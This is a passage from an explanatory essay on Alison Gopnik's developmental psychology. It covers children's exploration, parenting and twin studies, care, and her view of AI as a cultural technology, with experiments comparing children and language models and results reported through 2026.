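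When the evidence pointed neither way, four-year-olds averaged 0.93 situational explanations, 12- to 14-year-olds 0.24 and adults 0.38, so the teenagers started with a strong preference for explanations based on personality. But when the evidence favoured the situation, the teenagers gave more situational explanations than either six-year-olds or adults. If knowledge only made people more rigid, teenagers should have been nearly as stubborn as adults, as they were in the box experiment.

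Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescence may be an extra round of annealing for social life. But teenagers might just pay more attention to their peers, which would have the same effect without any general change in how they search. The study also doesn't show that the change comes with puberty, since the teenagers did not differ significantly from 9- to 11-year-olds. The 240 adults took the test online, and the data for the youngest children came from an earlier study. The preference for personality explanations is also weaker in several East Asian samples, so the pattern may differ there.

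A more recent experiment by Emily Liquin and Gopnik tests exploration more directly. Some blocks earned a reward on a machine and others caused a loss, depending on a combination of two features. For example, black striped blocks might cause a loss while black spotted ones were fine. After one loss, adults tended to avoid all the black blocks, so they never found out that they were wrong. Preschoolers kept trying them and learned the rule. This is good evidence that exploring can help children learn, although they may have kept going partly because the losses bothered them less. Liquin and Gopnik also note that adults dislike gambles with unknown odds, while five-year-olds do not seem to mind them.

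These results do not show that children are better learners in general. Gopnik herself says that adults "almost always do better on laboratory tasks". The block and doll tasks favour children because the experimenters made an unusual answer the right one. If most machines need only one cause, the adults' habit will serve them well outside the laboratory. Lucas and colleagues agree that adults have the advantage in familiar situations. Children are also worse than adults at making useful new tools, though they are good at thinking of new uses for old ones.

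Children can also be quite rigid. In one experiment described in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, 7- to 11-year-olds who had watched someone open a puzzle box came up with fewer new ways to open it. The wider evidence on how such flexibility develops "points in conflicting directions", according to *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures*. The block result seems fairly solid, since Gopnik's group repeated it with low-income families in Peru and with preschoolers in the US Head Start programme. It supports the narrower conclusion that young children accept an unusual general rule from a few clear examples more readily than adults do.

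### Gardeners, carpenters and twins

In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), Gopnik applied the idea of childhood as exploration to parents. She objects to the word "parenting", which became popular only in the 1970s. Being a parent is "not a form of work", she writes (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2016), and its goal should not be to sculpt a particular kind of adult. She compares parents who try to do this to a carpenter, who knows in advance what a chair should look like. She prefers the model of a gardener, who works just as hard but prepares a place where different plants can thrive, even in weather no one predicted. Gopnik told On Being that if parents did manage to shape a child to plan, they would defeat the point of childhood, which is to bring new variation into each generation.

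Her practical advice is less permissive than this may sound. She thinks young children need warmth, safety and plenty of time to play. School-age children need something more like an apprenticeship, in which they practise a real skill and a teacher tells them, sometimes bluntly, what they did wrong. According to PsychTalks' *Do we ever stop being curious?* (2026), some interviewers praised her message that parents should drop their specific goals, then asked for steps to become the kind of parent she calls a gardener.

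Even if Gopnik is right about why childhood evolved, it does not follow that any particular child will do better with a parent who acts like a gardener. Variation helps a population survive when conditions change, because some of its members will suit the new conditions. But parents care about one child or a few, and they can't accept losing some of them the way a gardener can accept losing some plants.

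Twin studies raise a different problem, that parents may have little effect of either kind. Researchers compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, the simplest calculation attributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.25), or 50%, of the variation to genes and 2 × 0.25 − 0.5, or zero, to the home the twins share. Studies of many adult traits have found that the shared home has a small effect. This supports Gopnik's case against parenting like a carpenter, but it also raises the question of what parenting like a gardener achieves.

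When Cowen raised twin studies, Gopnik replied that good care may make siblings less alike, because children who feel safe can try more things and develop in more directions. For example, the same two siblings might score 48 and 52 on some trait if raised in a restrictive home, but 30 and 70 in a supportive one. The average is 50 in both cases, even though the home has made a large difference. A method that measures the home's effect by how alike siblings are would not detect it.

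This is a good point about the method, but Gopnik gave Cowen little evidence that care works this way, mentioning only ecology and the variety among her own siblings. A better test would be whether siblings differ more in supportive families than in harsh ones. She also cited the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who, as she described it, found that twins are more alike in well-off families than in poor ones. That seems to conflict with her reply, which implies that twins in comfortable homes should differ more. Both could be true if comfort lets genetic differences show, so that identical twins stay similar while other siblings diverge. But genes would then matter more as care improved, which is close to Cowen's argument.

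Gopnik would rather drop the contrast between nature and nurture. She teaches with the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder that causes severe intellectual disability unless the child avoids a substance found in ordinary food. Because the disability requires both the gene and the diet, it can be misleading to assign a percentage to each. The example doesn't show how much ordinary differences between homes matter.

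### Mind & Matter

Gopnik also tried out many of these ideas in "Mind & Matter", her column in *The Wall Street Journal*. The first instalment, "Why Are Our Kids Useless? Because We're Smart", appeared on March 8, 2013. The column ran regularly until April 2021. The last entry in Gopnik's own list, *The Wall Street Journal Columns*, is a single later piece on AI from July 22, 2022, so 2013 to 2022 is a better date range than Wikipedia's 2013 to 2023. She wrote about 120 columns, roughly one a fortnight at first and later one a month.

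A typical column starts from a recent study or book, often by someone else, and connects it to everyday life. She wrote most often about children, but also about whales, voles, grandmothers, baseball, psychedelics and the television series *The Americans*. In January 2021 she described an experiment in which 2,400 people in Britain decided how an imaginary village should share its food. People with different politics gave surprisingly similar answers.

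"The Power of the Wandering Mind" (February 2021) describes a study Gopnik did with colleagues. She begins with her failure to concentrate on writing the column, as she looks at a video of her grandson, worries about Covid and wonders what to cook. In the study, 45 people pressed an arrow key more than 800 times in 40 minutes while the researchers recorded their brain waves and occasionally asked what they were thinking about. When people's minds wandered freely, they showed more of a brain-wave pattern that other researchers had linked to creativity. Gopnik concludes that letting the mind wander, as children do, has its merits. Her conclusion goes beyond the experiment as she describes it, which did not test whether wandering made anyone more creative.

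Two months later, in "The Many Minds of the Octopus", she took on an awkward case for her theory. Octopuses are clever, but they live for about a year and have no real childhood. They also have as many neurons in their eight arms as in their heads. She suggests that the arms may do the exploring, with the head taking control when it is time to mate, feed or flee. The idea is appealing, and she presents it as a guess. But it leaves her theory open to the complaint she had made about Friston, because it is hard to see what would count against the theory if animals with long childhoods support it and an animal with none has merely solved the same problem in another way.

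### Caring for children and elders

If children can explore only because someone looks after them, a theory of childhood also needs a theory of care. Some direct evidence supports this connection. Young rats will approach a signal that leads to a shock, apparently because it is informative, and they are especially likely to do so when their mother is present. Researchers have since found that a parent's presence has a similar effect on preschool children.

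Gopnik runs her caregiving project with the political scientist Margaret Levi, and published an article on the subject in *Daedalus* in 2023. She argues that the social sciences have neglected care because it does not fit their usual models. Economists do not count unpaid care in GDP. Theories of cooperation generally assume that people expect something in return, but a parent gives most to a baby who can give nothing back. Care also takes intelligence, because the carer has to work out what someone else needs and how far to let them decide for themselves, whether that person is a teenager who wants more freedom or an elderly father who should perhaps stop driving.

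Melis Muradoglu, a researcher in Gopnik's group, has begun to test whether children recognise this structure. In her stories, one alien gives another a sweater when it is cold. Sometimes the second alien returns the favour, and sometimes the first keeps giving without getting anything back. Gopnik told PsychTalks that children pick the one-sided pair as the mother and child, though the work was still at an early stage.

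The project has also led her to think about old age. Humans often live for decades after they can no longer have children, and in forager societies grandmothers help to keep toddlers alive while mothers nurse new babies. They also pass on stories, songs and skills. Gopnik thinks modern societies lose something when they separate the old from the young. Elders will be one subject of her next book, *Curious Children, Wise Elders*, which she told Cowen in October 2025 she was still writing. It had not appeared by January 2026, when PsychTalks described *The Gardener and the Carpenter* as her most recent book.

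## How Gopnik came to study AI, and what Gopnik says about it

Gopnik took several ideas from computer science, including simulated annealing, because she wanted an account of learning precise enough to test and computer scientists had the mathematics. For years she borrowed more from them than they did from her. By the late 2010s they also looked to her for ideas, because their systems needed enormous amounts of data to learn things that a four-year-old picks up from a few examples.

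### From causal maps to machine learning

The collaboration began around 2000, when Gopnik worked with Glymour on causal Bayes nets. They published on causal maps in 2002, and in 2006 they compared Bayes nets with neural networks as models of how children learn. Gopnik published with Tenenbaum in 2007 and later with Griffiths. In 2007 she and Schulz edited a book on causal learning. Its introduction, written as a correspondence, was titled "Causal Bayes nets for dummies, the psychology of causal inference for nerds".

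In *Making AI More Human* (*Scientific American*, 2017), Gopnik explained what she thought psychology could offer AI. She divided machine learning into two approaches. In the bottom-up approach, systems such as neural networks look for patterns in huge numbers of examples. After training on millions of emails labelled as spam or genuine, a network can learn that an email mentioning both "Nigeria" and a million-dollar prize is usually spam.

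Top-down systems start with hypotheses and work out what the evidence should look like if each is true. Gopnik's example was an email inviting her to write for a journal with a strange name. It had none of the usual signs of spam. But she knew that academics are greedy to publish, that some journals charge their authors, and that her work had nothing to do with the journal's title. From this single example, she guessed it was a scam.

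The first approach needs a lot of data, and the second needs someone to supply the right hypotheses. In 2015 Tenenbaum, Brenden Lake and others wrote a program that could learn an unfamiliar handwritten character from one example, because they had given it a general model of how people draw strokes. It did much better than deep learning on the same data. Gopnik argued that children combine the strengths of both approaches, since they learn from one or two examples and also form concepts that nobody gave them. She admitted that psychologists had "almost no idea" where this creativity comes from. She could therefore show engineers that such learning is possible and give them experiments to test for it, but she couldn't tell them how to build it. Most progress since 2017 has come from using the bottom-up approach on a far larger scale.

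In 2018 Aida Nematzadeh, Gopnik, Griffiths and two colleagues turned the false-belief task into short written stories and tested several question-answering systems on them. All the systems failed, because they could not keep track of what a character believed once it differed from the truth. From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded Gopnik's work through its Machine Common Sense programme, which aimed to give machines the everyday understanding that infants have. The Berkeley project was called Model-Building, Exploratory, Social System (MESS). Gopnik also joined the university's AI research group, and in 2023 she became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research's machine-learning programme.

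### Children and machines at the same box

The blicket detector is a good test for both children and machines, since neither can have seen the box before. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an on-screen version and tested 85 four- and five-year-olds at a science museum. The children had to produce their own evidence, whereas the experimenters had supplied it in the earlier study of children and undergraduates.

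Each child first watched a video of two machines. About half saw that one machine needed one blicket and the other needed two. For the rest, the video left the rules unclear. Each child then got a third machine with three new blocks, two of them blickets, and could experiment for as long as they liked.

There are eleven possibilities to tell apart. If the machine needs only one blicket, any of the seven non-empty sets of blocks could be the blickets, and if it needs two, only the four sets with at least two blocks could be. An ideal experimenter can find the answer in about 3.5 tests on average. Children who had seen both rules tried an average of 5.4 different combinations, and 71% of them produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the children who had not seen the rules. About two-thirds of the children tried the same blocks in a different order, and 18% tested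 the machine with nothing on it.

Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering more possibilities than the researchers had planned for, such as whether the order matters or whether the machine is unreliable. This is plausible, but they based it on looking through individual children's moves afterwards, and a distracted child might also repeat tests. The children also made mistakes about which blocks were blickets, although Gopnik wrote in her *Wall Street Journal* piece that July that "after a few trials they got the right answer".

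Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave machines a version of the same problem. Some were reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Over up to three million steps, they learned to find the blickets under the rules they practised on, but did badly under rules the researchers had held back. One reason may be, as the researchers point out, that the systems had only a handful of rules to learn from. They also started with no experience, while a four-year-old has spent years placing objects on top of one another.

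Language models have more background knowledge, at least in the form of text. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were given a description of what the children saw, plus a full set of tests on the new machine, so they did not have to explore. GPT-3 picked the right rule in both conditions that provided enough information to do so. But in all four conditions it also named blocks that were not blickets, including some from the other machines. PaLM named exactly the right blocks in the two conditions where the machine needed two blickets, and made mistakes in the other two. When it was also given two worked examples that covered both rules, it got everything right in the conditions that used those rules.

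In her July piece, Gopnik wrote that GPT-3 "bombed", but she did not mention PaLM's better results. The experiment seems to have used one answer per condition, which is too few to conclude much about either model.

Both models are now very old. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues tested newer ones on blicket problems. The newer models did well when one blicket was enough to activate the machine and worse when it took two, even with equally good evidence. Adults have the same bias, and the models' answers looked more like adults' than children's. This fits Gopnik's view that language models pick up the habits of the people who wrote their training text. But the researchers greatly reduced the bias by having the models list possible rules and eliminate those that did not fit the evidence, so the bias is not a fixed limit of language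 models.

### Imitation and innovation

One of Gopnik's columns as president of the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, begins with a four-year-old on a walk through the Berkeley campus with his mother, an AI researcher. He was puzzled by a clock at the top of a tall tower. After a few minutes he decided that someone had put it there so that children couldn't reach and break it. He probably thought of this explanation himself, though it was probably wrong.

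Gopnik calls this innovation, and contrasts it with imitation, which means learning what other people already know. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested the two separately. To test imitation, they asked questions such as which object goes best with a drawing compass, where the expected answer was a ruler. To test innovation, they asked which object could be used to draw a circle without a compass: the ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove. The teapot isn't usually associated with drawing, but one can trace around its base.

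| | Chose the associated object | Chose the useful object |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model | 60% | 9% |

These results support the distinction, since both models did worse on innovation and both groups of people did well on it. They are weaker evidence of a lasting gap, because OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart and the newer one came within ten points of the children. The paper's full title, which refers to what children can do that the models cannot, ends with "(Yet)".

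*KiVA* (2024), a test from Gopnik's group and other researchers, uses pictures of toys and household objects. A child or a model sees an object change in colour, size, number or orientation, and then must apply the same change to a new object. The models could usually identify which property had changed. They were worse at identifying exactly how it had changed and at applying the change to a new object, while children aged three to five did much better. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, which first appeared in 2024, so these scores are out of date.

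Gopnik's group has also returned to the question of what reward would make a machine explore as children do, which the blicket experiment raised for engineers. Rewarding it for lighting up the box would not work, because it could just put all the blocks on every time. One candidate is "empowerment", the subject of a paper with Yiu and others that Gopnik lists as in press. Empowerment measures how much information a learner's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose a dial has four positions and each reliably produces a different colour. If the learner chooses among them evenly, the dial scores two bits. It scores zero if every position gives the same colour, or if the colours change at random whatever the learner does. A machine with this reward would look for things that it can control and that can turn out in many ways, which are often good places to learn about cause and effect.

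### AI as a cultural technology

In June 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that LaMDA, the company's language model, had become sentient. Gopnik replied in the July piece that whether such models are intelligent is the wrong question. She called them cultural technologies, which, like writing, print and libraries, give people access to what other people know. In her view, asking whether GPT-3 knows about the world is like asking whether the University of California's library does.

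Gopnik extended the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They compared AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce what many people know to something simpler that others can use. A price, for example, sums up a great deal about supply and demand that no single buyer knows.

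Gopnik often makes the point with two folk tales. In the first, someone brings a clay figure, the golem, to life and loses control of it. She thinks people are wrong to tell this story about AI. She prefers the tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers add the carrots, onions and chicken. The John Templeton Foundation, which has also funded her research, reported a talk in Los Angeles where she said that AI companies depend in the same way on millions of writers and on the workers who label data and rate answers.

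Gopnik concludes that societies should treat AI as they learned to treat print, which spread both democratic ideas and libel. She wants a share of the profits for creators, clear legal responsibility for misinformation, and limits on the power of the few companies that control the technology. She said that even a hot-dog stand has to follow all sorts of regulations. Several listeners worried that she was underestimating the danger from AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She replied that the golem story distracts people from the real worries.

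The idea of a cultural technology explains well where the models' knowledge comes from and who might deserve payment for it, but it is less helpful for thinking about what happens when a model acts. Current AI systems can send emails and run programs, which a library can't do. Gopnik told Conversations with Tyler that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent but won't change the world much, while print did. The comparison shows that a technology can matter a great deal without being an agent, but it doesn't show that a very capable agent would have as little effect as a kitten.

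### The argument with Cowen

Cowen told her in October 2025 that this view ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and could already prove some theorems. Gopnik disagreed, saying that people have written down the steps they took to solve problems, and that the models find patterns in those steps and reproduce them, like a child who has learned a formula for multiplication. Cowen said GPT-5 beat most human economists on problems he had just made up. Gopnik asked whether it would ever have a new insight about economics, or only apply existing methods. She was "pretty skeptical", but added that "we don't know".

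Her account leaves out part of how these models learn. They start from human text, but developers also train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, even if no person ever wrote anything like it. Gopnik also told Cowen that the models still make things up because they are trained to give answers people like, whereas even babies try to find out what is true. That is a fair criticism of training on human ratings, but it does not apply to training on checked mathematics.

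Gopnik said that two-year-olds get new data by experimenting on real things, and she saw a "giant gap" between what language models could do and what robots could do. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and found out something nobody around it knew.

### Her claims and the results of 2026

Gopnik kept to this view in the following months. In the Los Angeles talk, which the Foundation had reported by March 2026, she said that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it. *Human minds are not machines*, HowTheLightGetsIn's publicity for her 2026 talk at the Hay festival, presents people as explorers rather than "prediction engines". In July she published *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) in *The Humanist Review*, a Microsoft AI publication. It adds a third story, about a digital child, to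 those of the golem and the stone soup. This idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine might learn about the world as a child does.

Her doubts about new insights have not held up in mathematics. In "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. The models learned a great deal from human proofs, as human mathematicians do. Their work could still be described as reproducing patterns of human reasoning, but if that can solve a problem experts could not solve for 35 years, the description no longer identifies a limit on what the models can do. The proof does not meet her other standard, an experiment that reveals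 something new about the world, because mathematics does not need experiments.

The results on exploration are closer to her own research. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must act to discover the rules and the goal. In "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the environments and that the leading models scored under 1%. Gopnik's "terrible" was a fair description at the time. "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. At least one large model can now explore an unfamiliar environment and learn its rules. In *Possible Minds* (2019), Gopnik had written that the most sophisticated AIs were "still far from"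 solving problems that are easy for four-year-olds. That was right in 2019, but as a general statement it is now out of date.

When someone at the Los Angeles talk asked what would change her mind, Gopnik described a system that could "explore the actual external world autonomously" and revise its ideas based on what it found. ARC-AGI-3 tests this only in simulation. Robots have also improved. "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This narrows the gap she described to Cowen, but her point about learning from the physical world still stands, because people chose the robot's task, whereas a two-year-old with a spoon and an avocado decides what to try. The robot's success rate doesn't show whether it could do that.

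Around 2016 or 2017, Gopnik called talk of the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people, "just silly". This has not happened so far. But the idea depends on machines being able to do original research, and they can now do it in mathematics, so the idea is much harder to dismiss.
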